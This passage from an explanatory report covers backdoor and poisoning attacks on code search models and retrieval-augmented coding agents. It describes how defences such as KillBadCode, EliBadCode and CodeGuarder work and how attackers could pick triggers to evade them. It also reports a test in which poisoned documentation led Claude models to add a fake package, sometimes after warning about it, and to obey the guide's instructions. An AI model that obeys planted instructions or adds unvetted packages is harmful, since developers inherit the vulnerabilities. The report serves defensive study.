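| RAG-Pull, one side altered | The query, and similarity scores from the victim's retriever | None |
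| RAG-Pull, both sides altered | The text of the query and a snippet in the index | None |

With a reranker, the added text has to score well on a second model too. Ye and colleagues concede that reranking might weaken strings optimised on a simple retriever, but they didn't test this. Work on general text suggests that a reranker won't always stop such attacks. Bigdeli and Khosrojerdi (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained a language model to write passages that rank high, and report that the passages work on embedding retrievers, cross-encoders and rankers built from language models. None of these studies tested attacks on rerankers in code search.

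## Which defences detect the poison or limit its effect?

The two standard detectors of poisoned training data do little better than chance on code search. A newer filter, KillBadCode, detected every poisoned function in its main tests and about 94% when the attack was designed to evade it. Defences for retrieved code are weaker so far. The CodePoisonRAG attack succeeded for 40% to 71% of requests against CodeGuarder, a tool that adds security advice to the prompt.

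A detector's recall is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. A useful detector needs a recall well above its false positive rate, because flagging 8% of all samples at random would give 8% for both.

### Outliers among the representations

Both standard detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, come from image recognition. Each begins by training a model on the suspect data, in the hope that the model represents poisoned samples differently from clean ones.

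Activation clustering uses the k-means algorithm to split the representations into two groups. The algorithm picks two centres, then repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its group until the groups stop changing. The defender then treats the smaller group as the poison.

Spectral signatures instead give each sample an outlier score:

scoreᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

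Here R(xᵢ) is the model's representation of sample i, R̄ is the average representation, and v is the direction along which the representations vary most. Suppose nine clean functions sit at −0.2 along v and one poisoned function sits at 1.8. Their scores are 0.04 and 3.24, so the poisoned function stands out. But if most of the variation comes from something else, such as function length, the trigger hardly affects the score.

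Wan and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defence against their own attack. They removed the highest-scoring samples, setting the share to remove at 1.5 times the poisoning rate. A real defender would have to guess that rate.

| Model | Trigger | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Logging code, fixed | 26.67% | 4.59% |
| BiRNN | Logging code, grammar | 3.10% | 6.04% |
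| Transformer | Logging code, fixed | 7.84% | 6.35% |
| Transformer | Logging code, grammar | 4.85% | 6.46% |
| CodeBERT | Logging code, fixed | 6.10% | 8.63% |
| CodeBERT | Logging code, grammar | 9.76% | 8.32% |

Only the first result is clearly better than chance. On BiRNN, the detector flagged functions with the fixed trigger almost six times as often as clean ones. When the trigger's text varied, the detector flagged functions containing it only half as often as clean ones.

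Even a recall of 26.67% might do little to stop the attack. If the attacker has poisoned every "file" pair, nearly three quarters of those pairs remain after filtering, all with the trigger. Leaving a quarter of the "file" pairs clean sharply weakened the attack on BiRNN, but the filter only deletes poisoned pairs and doesn't restore the clean originals. Wan and colleagues report how much poison the filter caught, but not how a model trained on the remaining data ranks planted snippets.

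Sun and colleagues tested both detectors on CodeBERT and CodeT5. Activation clustering did worse than chance in all 16 cases. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Model and target word | Logging code, fixed | Logging code, grammar | BADCODE, fixed | BADCODE, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, "file" | 32.76% / 35.49% | 27.22% / 34.67% | 16.61% / 27.43% | 12.46% / 17.37% |
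| CodeBERT, "data" | 7.96% / 9.38% | 7.82% / 9.38% | 3.80% / 7.55% | 7.25% / 7.48% |
| CodeT5, "file" | 13.38% / 18.18% | 12.46% / 17.37% | 10.99% / 14.57% | 12.79% / 18.24% |
| CodeT5, "data" | 13.52% / 14.57% | 13.66% / 19.64% | 16.20% / 26.73% | 13.59% / 19.62% |

At its highest recall, 32.76%, the detector flagged a larger share of the clean code than of the poison. Reversing the verdicts and keeping only the smaller group wouldn't help either. For BADCODE's fixed trigger with "file" on CodeBERT, that would remove 83% of the poison but also 73% of the clean code.

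Spectral signatures performed closer to chance, with a recall of 5.25% to 8.50% and a false positive rate of 7.12% to 9.71%. For the fixed logging code with "file" on CodeBERT, the detector caught 7.84% of the poisoned functions and flagged 7.60% of the clean ones. Recall exceeded the false positive rate in only four of the 16 cases, and never by much more than one percentage point.

Wan and colleagues blame the complexity of source code, which makes it hard to choose a representation that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The task itself may also make detection harder. In image recognition, a poisoned picture often has the wrong label, so it differs from the other pictures in its class. Code search has no classes, and a poisoned function usually still matches its description. Its trigger is only one of many differences between it and other functions.

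### Hiding one token at a time

Qi and colleagues tried two detectors on BadCS, an attack in which the attacker trains the model. One of them, spectral signatures, had a recall of 5.50% to 28.85%. The false positive rates imply that it removed about 13.6% of the samples, so removing the same number at random would have caught about the same share of the poison. Spectral signatures had a higher recall than this chance level in 11 of 24 cases, and about twice the chance level in the best case.

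The other detector, backdoor keyword identification, hides each token in turn and measures how much the function's representation changes. A large change suggests that the token is a trigger. The table gives the detector's recall across Python and Java.

| Trigger | BiRNN and Transformer | CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| New function name | 86–100% | 71–90% |
| Added statements | 29–100% | 0% |

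Hiding one token removes much of a trigger in a name but leaves most of a logging statement in place, so a pre-trained model can probably still recognise the statement from its other tokens. This may explain the zeros, but not why the method often worked on added statements in the two simpler models.

These results probably rest on very few poisoned functions. Every recall is a multiple of 1/14 for Python and 1/10 for Java, which suggests that the tests contained 14 and 10 poisoned functions respectively. The false positive rates are also consistent with a detector that always flagged as many functions as were poisoned, a number that a real defender wouldn't know.

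A developer who downloads a BadCS model couldn't use either method to filter its training data anyway, because the attacker keeps that data.

### Can people spot the triggers?

Sun and colleagues asked six students to find 25 altered functions among 100, after showing three of them examples of backdoors in images and the other three examples in text. The students found the logging code easily but struggled with BADCODE's suffixes. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really were altered, and F1 combines precision with recall.

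| Examples shown | Trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Logging code, grammar | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Images | BADCODE, mixed | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Images | BADCODE, fixed | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Text | Logging code, grammar | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Text | BADCODE, mixed | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Text | BADCODE, fixed | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

A student who marked all 100 functions as poisoned without reading them would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. The F1 score would be 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.40, about the same as the students' scores on BADCODE.

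Still, the students did better than chance. They were right 38% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They also disagreed a lot. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two groups scored 0.22 and 0.18 for BADCODE, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for the logging code.

Reading functions one at a time is a poor way to find this kind of trigger, because a variable name like `expired_ite` looks ordinary on its own. The ending looks suspicious when it appears in thousands of unrelated functions.

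### KillBadCode and the naturalness of code

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces KillBadCode, which looks for tokens that seem out of place across the whole dataset. It relies on human code being repetitive enough that even a simple statistical model can predict much of it. A trigger breaks these patterns and makes the code harder to predict.

The defender first trains a small language model on about 2,000 clean functions. It is a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts a function, and a lower value means that the code looks more natural. The filter then deletes one token at a time from each function in the suspect dataset and computes

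δ = (cross-entropy of the function) − (cross-entropy without the token)

If δ is positive, the function looks more natural without that token. The filter sums each token's positive values across all functions, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and deletes every training pair whose code contains any of them.

Suppose deleting `hex` from a function gives a δ of 0.20 and deleting `rb` gives 0.05. In a single function, `hex` looks more suspicious. But if these values hold in 100 functions for `hex` and 2,500 for `rb`, the totals are 20 for `hex` and 125 for `rb`, so `rb` looks more suspicious overall. These numbers are invented, but Sun and colleagues show the same reversal for the two tokens.

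This is why the filter does better than ONION, a defence for ordinary text that checks each sample separately. On code search, ONION caught 43% of the poisoned functions and wrongly flagged 80% of the clean ones.

The language model works well because it is limited. In a test on defect detection, replacing it with CodeBERT lowered recall from 100% to 60% and raised the false positive rate from 4% to 65%. CodeBERT can use the rest of the function to predict an unusual token, so the trigger stands out less.

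The code search experiment used 251,820 Python pairs, with "file" as the target word. KillBadCode caught all the poisoned functions from every attack. The table also gives the planted snippets' ANR for a clean model, a poisoned model, and a model trained on the filtered data.

| Attack | False positive rate | ANR, clean | ANR, poisoned | ANR, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADCODE, fixed | 1.11% | 46% | 5% | 56% |
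| BADCODE, mixed | 1.38% | 46% | 5% | 42% |
| Dead code, fixed | 3.10% | 49% | 5% | 61% |
| Dead code, grammar | 4.69% | 51% | 2% | 56% |
| CodePoisoner, renamed variable | 20.31% | 43% | 8% | 62% |
| Average | 6.12% | 47% | 5% | 55% |

After filtering, the planted snippets were back near the middle of the list or below it. Filtering reduced search quality only slightly. The average MRR was 0.801 after filtering, compared with 0.802 for the poisoned models and 0.815 for the clean ones. Even for CodePoisoner, where the filter removed a fifth of the clean code, the MRR was 0.799. The filter took 43 minutes, while activation clustering and spectral signatures each took almost eight hours because they must first train a full search model.

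The reported precision raises some doubts about the test setup. Sun and colleagues say they poisoned 1% of the training samples, or about 2,500 pairs. At that rate, a false positive rate of 1.11% would flag nearly 2,800 clean pairs, so precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, would be a little under 50%. But they report a precision of 99.11%, which is possible only if the test contained roughly as many poisoned functions as clean ones.

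The undefended attack is also suspiciously strong. In the original BADCODE experiments, poisoning 1.6% of all pairs gave an ANR of 31.61% on CodeBERT, whereas here a reported 1% gives 4.71%. The researchers may have used more poison than they state. This doesn't necessarily undermine the filter, because its recall on a code repair task stayed at 100% when they varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. They didn't test rates below 1%, where the trigger's total would be smaller and might not rank in the top ten.

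The comparison with the older detectors may not be fair either. For three of the five attacks, the results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are identical to those in the 2023 BADCODE paper, which poisoned about 6% of the pairs.

KillBadCode's ability to detect poison depends heavily on its tokenizer. Replacing its usual CodeLlama tokenizer with CodeBERT's reduced average recall for defect detection from 100% to 8%. The researchers explain that CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts code into larger pieces, which can hide a short trigger inside a longer token.

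### When the attacker knows about the filter

An attacker who knows how KillBadCode works would choose a trigger that looks more natural. Sun and colleagues tested two such attacks. MixUp uses CodeBERT to predict a word that would fit at a given place in the code, then looks for a token whose embedding lies between that word's and the intended trigger's. BadCode-PPL tries BADCODE's five tokens on different variables and keeps the combination that CodeBERT scores as most predictable.

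On code search, the filter still detected 94.06% of the poisoned functions from MixUp and 94.31% from BadCode-PPL, with false positive rates of about 6%. If 2,500 pairs were poisoned, about 150 would remain.

However, both attacks use CodeBERT to judge what looks natural, while the filter uses a 4-gram model, and the researchers' measurements show that the two models score triggers differently. Under the 4-gram model, `rb` is over ten times as surprising as any other token they list, but under CodeBERT it is no more surprising than several common tokens. An attacker could train a 4-gram model on public code and use it to choose triggers. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker.

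Such an attacker would need a token common enough to escape the filter but rare enough for the model to associate with the target word. A very common token like `get`, which appears in 61% of the Python functions, hardly disturbs the code's naturalness but makes a poor trigger. BADCODE's results for individual tokens suggest that a token meeting both requirements is difficult to find, but they don't rule it out.

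KillBadCode checks only code, so it would miss a trigger in a comment. It also can't find a single snippet planted in an index, because one function adds almost nothing to any token's total. If the snippet ranks high because it fits the task, there is no trigger to find.

### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Someone who downloads a search model has no training data to filter, so they have to examine the model itself. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* presents EliBadCode, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. The defender needs full access to the model and a few clean samples, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target word.

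For a model that classifies code, EliBadCode looks for a string of tokens t that makes clean functions receive a suspected label y:

t* = argmin_t (1/n) Σᵢ L( f(sᵢ ⊕ t), y )

Here s₁ to sₙ are the clean functions, ⊕ means adding the string to a function, f is the model, and L is the loss for the label y. If one label is much easier to produce this way than the others, the model probably has a backdoor for it. In code search, the defender also has to find a target word, and looks for a string that raises a function's similarity to queries containing that word.

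CodeBERT has 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary, so even a two-token trigger has about 2.5 billion possible combinations, too many to test one by one. To narrow the search, EliBadCode discards tokens that couldn't be part of a normal name and uses gradients to choose among the rest. It inserts the candidates into names that have little influence on the model's output, because otherwise it might find a string that confuses any model instead of the trigger the attacker planted.

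After EliBadCode finds a likely trigger, it removes any tokens in the trigger that have no effect, then fine-tunes the model to break the link between the trigger and the target.

The researchers tested three attacks, including BADCODE, on defect detection, clone detection and code search, using CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. Their main result was for BADCODE on defect detection, where the average attack success rate fell from 99.76% to 2.64% and accuracy fell by 0.01%. That result can't be applied to code search, because defect detection has only two labels to check, whereas any common word could be the target in a search model. An attack on search can also partly succeed, since a snippet that drops from first place to fifth is still on the first page.

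EliBadCode targets triggers in names and doesn't cover added statements like the logging code. The researchers argue that people and static analysis tools can easily find such statements. The three attacks also don't include BadCS, which is much stronger.

### Adding security advice to the prompt

Cleaning the training data or the model doesn't stop an attacker who plants vulnerable code in the index of a clean system. CodeGuarder, presented in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), is designed to limit the damage after retrieval. It breaks the user's request into sub-tasks and searches a separate collection of security knowledge for each one. The code-generating model then receives this knowledge along with the retrieved code.

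For a request to return a log file by name, one sub-task might be opening a file at a path the user supplies, and the advice could be to check that the path stays inside the log folder. CodeGuarder chooses the advice by comparing it with the sub-tasks, so it doesn't need to recognise that a retrieved snippet is vulnerable. But the vulnerable snippet therefore stays in the prompt, and the generator has to follow general advice instead of a concrete example that does the opposite.

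Gadey and colleagues ran their 85 CodePoisonRAG requests with and without this defence.

| Generator | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CodeGuarder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 79 | 60 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 | 25% |

In the CodeLlama run, 84 of the 85 planted snippets still reached the prompt, so CodeGuarder works almost entirely by changing how the model uses them. With safe snippets and no defence, CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code for 25 requests. The defended system under attack therefore wrote vulnerable code far more often than an undefended one with a clean knowledge base. Gadey and colleagues don't report how many of those 25 outputs CodeGuarder would have fixed.

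Qwen benefited most, perhaps because it is a general-purpose model and follows written advice better than the two code-specialised models. Gadey and colleagues note this difference but tested only one general-purpose model, so it may be specific to Qwen.

The benefit also varied by weakness, with no clear pattern across models. For command injection, CodeLlama's vulnerable outputs dropped from five to two, while all five of DeepSeek-Coder's remained vulnerable. For cross-site scripting, Qwen's vulnerable outputs dropped from six to one, while CodeLlama's dropped only from ten to nine. Each weakness was tested with just five or ten requests, so individual results could easily be due to chance.

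CodeGuarder reduced the success rate on Qwen by about 40 percentage points with either of two models judging the code. The rate fell from 80% to 40% with GLM-5.1 as the judge, and from 100% to 61% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which classified more of the code as vulnerable.

CodeGuarder makes prompts and answers longer. The average token count rose from 1,238 to 2,236, and the time per request rose from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds on a laptop.

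The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence, so the planted snippets weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could choose a weakness that the security collection covers poorly, or add a check that appears to follow the advice but doesn't work.

### Rewording the query

A system could also reword each request before searching, so that planted code written for one exact wording no longer matches. Gadey and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama without CodeGuarder. The average similarity between the requests and the planted snippets fell from 0.772 to 0.724, but all 85 snippets still reached the top three. The attack succeeded for 78 requests, down from 79.

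This is unsurprising, because the planted code performs the task the user wants, so any rewording that preserves the task will also preserve the match. Rewording might work better against hidden characters in a query, if the language model that rewords it doesn't copy them, but Gadey and colleagues' attack didn't use any.

### Checking where the code comes from

Gadey and colleagues didn't test provenance checks, text normalisation or vulnerability scanning, so the case for these measures rests on how the attacks work.

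A provenance check records which project and version each snippet came from and admits only snippets from approved sources. An index limited to a company's own reviewed code would block outside attackers, but developers would lose access to public examples. A looser rule, such as accepting any popular repository, offers less protection because attackers can fake popularity.

Provenance does not show whether code is safe. The vulnerable OAuthLib function came from the library's own repository and would pass any check on its origin. However, a tool that had recorded the version could have removed the function once the National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw.

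Version records could also help against the attack by Lin and colleagues, which plants old vulnerable versions of functions alongside the fixed ones. Grouping near-identical functions and keeping only the latest version from the original project would remove the planted copy. This would work less well if the attacker had rewritten the snippet so heavily that it no longer resembled the original.

### Normalising text before the search

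Normalisation removes details that don't affect what the code does, such as hidden characters. If a tool deletes these from both queries and snippets before computing the embeddings, each altered text becomes identical to its clean version, so RAG-Pull has no effect. The tool must remove every hidden character the attacker could use, but it may need exceptions because some languages and emoji rely on invisible joining characters.

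Deleting comments would remove ImportSnare's recommendations and CodePoisonRAG's false safety claims, but CodePoisonRAG worked almost as well on CodeLlama without the claims. Deleting comments would also make ordinary search worse if the model relies on them to match code with queries.

Replacing every name with a neutral placeholder would remove BADCODE's triggers and undo the renaming attack, but it would also remove much of the information search models use to find the right function.

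### Scanning for the weakness itself

A vulnerability scanner looks for the bait, so it doesn't matter how the attacker raised the snippet's rank. An operator could scan the whole index, only the snippets retrieved for a request, or the generated code.

Lin and colleagues' judge caught about 74% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 14% of the fixed ones. As a rough estimate, a scanner with those rates would catch about 63 of the 85 planted snippets in the CodePoisonRAG index and wrongly flag about 1,700 of the 12,053 safe functions. Reviewing all the flagged functions by hand would take a lot of time.

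False alarms do less harm at retrieval. If the scanner flags one of the top three snippets, the system can drop it and use the next candidate, which is usually also relevant. A false alarm might make the answer slightly worse, but nobody has to review it.

Scanning the generated code also catches flaws that the model would have written without poisoning. With the same 74% recall, a scanner would miss about 20 of the 79 vulnerable outputs CodeLlama produced under attack.

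These estimates assume that the attacker doesn't choose the bait to evade the scanner. Some flaws are easy to recognise, such as a file that the program never closes. The regular expression in OAuthLib is harder to catch because it is valid code, and a scanner would have to detect that it accepts malformed addresses. Many scanners also need to trace where a value comes from, which a single function may not show. For example, a shell command built from `path` is dangerous if a stranger controls `path` but may be harmless if the program sets it.

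ImportSnare is easier to stop because it relies on a fake package name appearing in the generated code. A tool can compare every import in that code with a list of approved packages and block any that aren't listed before the developer installs them. The check doesn't depend on how the name got into the code, so it would also stop a package name that the model had made up.

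## Which coding tools in use are exposed to this attack?

Cursor and GitHub Copilot use embedding models to find code, so a backdoor in one of those models could change what they retrieve. Claude Code's built-in search doesn't use an embedding model. All three tools can still pick up planted code that gets into a project. In a March 2026 test, poisoned documentation led Claude Code to add a fake package to the programs it was writing. There appears to be no publicly known case of a poisoned code search model in a coding product.

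### How the assistants find code

These tools are coding agents, in which a language model decides what to search for, reads the results and edits files. Their makers change them often, so the descriptions below include dates where the makers give them.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* (as of May 2026), the editor splits an open project into blocks such as functions and classes, and a custom embedding model turns each block into a vector. The same model encodes the query, as in the bi-encoders that most of the attacks target. The agent also uses grep, which finds exact text or patterns. Cursor reports that using both raises accuracy on questions about a codebase by 12.5% compared with grep alone.

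Copilot also combines the two. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (March 2026) announced an embedding-based search for an agent that already had grep. In GitHub's tests, tasks took 2% less time and quality stayed the same. Copilot has more search tools in the editor Visual Studio Code. In an example from Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* (undated), a developer asks the agent to add error handling to a payment service. The agent might find the payment code by meaning, use grep to find existing error handling, and trace where other code calls the payment functions.

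Claude Code, by contrast, searches a codebase without building an index. It goes through the folders, reads files, runs grep and follows references, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (May 2026). Anthropic argues that an index can become outdated and return a function that the team renamed two weeks earlier. But Anthropic is defending its own design, and Cursor updates its index every five minutes.

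Other tools also follow one design or the other. *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026) describes a search for GitLab's assistant, Duo, that embeds the query and finds the nearest vectors in the project's index. According to Zed's undated documentation, the editor's agent has a grep tool and a file-name search.

The table shows which attacks could work against each retrieval method. A tool that combines several methods is exposed to the attacks on each.

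| How the tool finds material | Examples | Backdoored embedding model | Planted code | Planted public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search of the open project | Cursor, Copilot, GitLab Duo | Possible | Possible, if it gets into the project | No |
| Embedding search of another GitHub repository | Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Possible | Possible, if it is in that repository | No |
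| Grep and file search | Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code, Zed | No | Possible, if it matches the search | No |
| Fetching web pages | Claude Code, Zed | No | Possible, if it is on the page | Possible |
| Documentation service | Any agent connected to one | Only if the service uses such a model | Possible, in its code examples | Possible |

Copilot's search of other repositories is the closest match to the experiments, because it can return public code that the developer doesn't control. An agent might use it to look up a function in a library. But the search covers one named repository at a time, while the experiments mixed functions from thousands of projects. So an attacker would have to get code into the library's repository or persuade the developer to search a different one.

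### Could an attacker poison the embedding model?

GitHub trained Copilot's embedding model partly on public code. It used InfoNCE, a softmax loss like the one Husain and colleagues used, and added hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look almost right. The hard negatives came from public repositories and from internal code at Microsoft and GitHub.

An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the attack needs poisoned functions to be the correct answers. A poisoned function used as a hard negative would weaken the link between the target word and the trigger.

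Adding code to a repository that Copilot indexes wouldn't poison the model either, because GitHub promises in documentation from September 2026 not to train models on indexed repositories. In its search documentation, Cursor describes its model as custom but doesn't say what data it was trained on, so the documentation doesn't show how easily an outsider could tamper with that data.

Some training pipelines have filters that would stop certain attacks. Nomic trained its code embedding model on pairs of comments and functions, the same kind of data that the attacks poison. Before training, it used another embedding model to compare each comment with all the code, and kept the pair only if the comment's paired function was among the two closest matches. This filter should remove most of Qi and colleagues' mismatched pairs.

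The filter would probably miss most of BADCODE's pairs, because their functions still match their comments. But if the attacker published 20 near-identical copies of a function with the same comment, at most two could be among the two closest matches, so the attacker would need many different functions, as they would to get past CodeSearchNet's duplicate filter.

Even a backdoored model would control only part of an agent's search. The experiments measured one ranked list, but Copilot and Cursor can follow an embedding search with grep and then read whole files. A planted snippet that ranked first would still reach the language model, but other code for the same task might reach it too. GitHub's 2% time saving from embedding search suggests that Copilot often doesn't need it. Cursor's larger gain, which is greatest in projects with at least 1,000 files, suggests that its agent depends on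 embedding search more.

Claude Code users can also add an embedding model themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools, and OpenMC, a physics simulation project, uses it to let coding agents search its code and documentation by meaning. Whoever sets up such a search chooses the model, and if they download a backdoored one from a public hub, they are in the same position as the victim in Li and colleagues' VenomRACG attack, even though the agent came with only keyword search.

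### Why keyword search ignores the trigger

Grep has no learned weights, so poisoned training pairs can't affect its results. It checks whether text matches a pattern, so containing `wb` doesn't make a snippet more likely to be returned unless the agent searches for `wb`.

A trigger can stop a search from finding a snippet. If the attacker has renamed the planted function `remove_file_wb`, an agent's search for the whole word `remove_file` will usually miss it, because most pattern languages treat the underscore as part of a word. A substring search for `remove_file` would find it, along with every safe function whose name contains those characters.

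The attacker can instead give the planted function an ordinary name, or add a comment containing words that an agent is likely to search for. Neither method requires knowledge of any model. Grep only matches text, so it can't distinguish a function that checks a path from one that passes it unchecked to the shell.

Tools differ in what they show the agent after a match. According to Visual Studio Code, every match from a text search or grep becomes part of the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. Claude Code's Grep tool returns only file paths by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the agent has to open a file before it sees any code. On macOS and Linux, however, Claude Code normally runs grep as a shell command, which usually prints the matching lines.

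A planted match is less likely to matter when the search term is very common. Anthropic notes that grep can return thousands of matches for a common function name in a large codebase, and that Claude uses up context opening files to find the relevant one. A planted function would be just one of those matches, whereas a learned trigger is meant to move it to the top of neural search results.

Once developers install a plugin, Claude Code can also use a language server, a program that works out which definition each name in the code refers to. If an attacker plants a function that has the same name as a safe one but is never called, a grep search for that name finds both, while a language server search for references to the safe function leaves out the planted one.

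### How planted code gets into a private project

Searching only the developer's own project keeps out most of the public code an attacker could publish. Cursor keeps this protection even when colleagues share an index. *Securely indexing large codebases* (Stribling, 2026) explains that new users can start from a teammate's index, because copies of a codebase within an organisation are 92% alike on average. The server compares hashes, which are fingerprints of the file contents, and drops any result from a file the user doesn't have, so if one colleague had cloned a malicious repository, its code wouldn't appear in another's search.

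The same check does not protect against a malicious file that both colleagues already have. Outside code can enter a private project when a team merges an outsider's contribution, pastes a function from a website or copies a library's source into the repository. Ye and colleagues note that developers rarely check every file after cloning a repository, so local files can contain poisoned code.

New code also becomes searchable quickly. Cursor checks for changes every five minutes, and GitHub says Copilot's index usually includes the latest changes within seconds of a new conversation starting. If a developer opens an outsider's branch in Cursor just to review it, Cursor might index its code before the review is finished. Once the developer switches back, the next update should remove that code from the index.

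Installed libraries are less exposed than this suggests, at least in embedding search. Dependencies usually sit in folders such as `node_modules`, which projects list in a `.gitignore` file to keep them out of version control. Cursor and Visual Studio Code leave folders on that list out of their indexes. This exclusion doesn't cover libraries whose source the team has committed to the repository.

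Agents can still open the excluded files in other ways. Visual Studio Code ignores the exclusion if the developer has the file open or has selected text in it. Claude Code's file-name search includes files that `.gitignore` excludes by default, while its Grep tool skips them unless the agent gives the path directly. An agent may also reach a library's source by following a function call to its definition.

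Planting a flawed example in a library seems a roundabout attack, because the library can already run malicious code on the developer's machine. It could still be useful to an attacker who wants the flaw to remain in the project after the team removes the library. An agent might also copy a vulnerable function into the project's own code from a legitimate library with old bugs, like OAuthLib.

### Reading pages from the web

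A private project loses much of its protection when a coding tool can access the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists web search and outside services among the things the agent can use. Ye and colleagues expect web access to make attacks easier, since anyone can post code on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

Claude Code's page-fetching tool usually converts a page to Markdown and uses a separate model call to extract what the agent asked for, so the main model doesn't receive the raw page. The extraction could leave out a planted example that is irrelevant to the question, but it would probably keep planted code that answers a question about how to do something.

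When Claude Code is in the mode that asks for permission, it still fetches pages from a built-in list of documentation sites without asking. In auto mode, now the default in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code, it generally doesn't ask about other sites either. Every fetch first goes through a safety check on the domain, but a trusted domain can host code written by a stranger.

### Tests on tools in use

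Ye and colleagues report that ImportSnare, their fake-package attack, also worked on Cursor and Copilot. They give no success rates for these tools because they found large-scale tests on them difficult. This shows that the attack can work on products, but the success rates from their laboratory tests can't be applied to those products.

LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a larger test. In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested Claude Code with Context Hub, a service that supplies agents with documentation written by volunteers. He prepared two poisoned guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each referred to a package that didn't exist in its installation commands and code examples.

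Shmueli ran each guide 40 times on each of three Claude models. The table shows how many runs added the fake package to the project's code or its list of required packages, and how many produced a warning about it.

| Model | Fake package, Plaid | Fake package, Stripe | Warning, Plaid | Warning, Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 21 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Opus | 0 | 0 | 30 | 9 |

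Results ranged from complete success to complete failure depending on the model. More reasoning also seemed to make Sonnet less likely to add the package, which it did in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package but still added it. Shmueli doesn't give the models' version numbers, so the results may not apply to later versions.

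The test setup made the attack more likely to succeed. The agent had instructions to always consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in its documentation, and the request named the guide to fetch. The test therefore does not measure how often an agent would retrieve a poisoned guide on its own.

Shmueli also served the guides from his own machine instead of submitting them to the public collection. This was the responsible choice, but it means nobody tested whether the maintainers would have accepted them. According to SC Media, he saw no evidence of automated scanning in the public repository but couldn't rule out internal checks. He discloses that he develops a competing product.

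The guides also contained direct instructions, so the results don't measure copying alone. An agent that repeats an import line from an example is copying planted code, but one that runs an installation command because the guide says so is obeying an instruction. The published totals combine the code files and the package list. The guides also told the agent to add the package to the project's standing instructions for AI tools, which was measured separately. Opus did so in 15 of the 80 runs even though it never used the package in code, which shows that an agent can obey a guide's instructions without copying its code.

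A flaw in Context7, another documentation service, also involves agents obeying an attacker's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes how an attacker could register a library and add malicious rules, which the service passed to agents unfiltered. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* lists credential theft and file deletion as possible results. Because the agent carries out the harmful action itself, the attack doesn't depend on a developer adopting vulnerable code or on how a search model ranks code.

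These were all demonstrations by researchers. Ye and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they knew of no real attack on retrieval-augmented code generation. Since then, there appears to have been no confirmed public case of an attacker's planted code or documentation leading an assistant to copy a vulnerability or add a malicious package.

### What a laboratory result means for a product

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that products are safe, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary search almost unchanged and gives users little reason to suspect it. Someone who found a vulnerable function written by an agent would need the search results from that session to tell whether the function came from a planted snippet. They would also need a clean model for comparison to tell whether a backdoor had raised the snippet's rank. Otherwise, the vulnerability would look like an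 ordinary mistake by the language model.

The laboratory results show that a model trained with a loss like Copilot's can learn a harmful association, but not that anyone could get enough poisoned pairs into GitHub's or Cursor's training data, or that the trigger would survive the companies' filters and further training. BADCODE's success rate on CodeBERT therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to a Copilot user.

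Results for planted code apply more directly, because the attacker doesn't have to change the model. But the CodePoisonRAG experiments gave small generators three retrieved snippets, while a current agent can run more searches and read the surrounding files. A direct test would add a vulnerable helper function to a private project, give the agent ordinary tasks without pointing it to the file, and compare the results with those from a repaired version of the function. Running the test with embedding search on and off would also show how much the ranking contributes.
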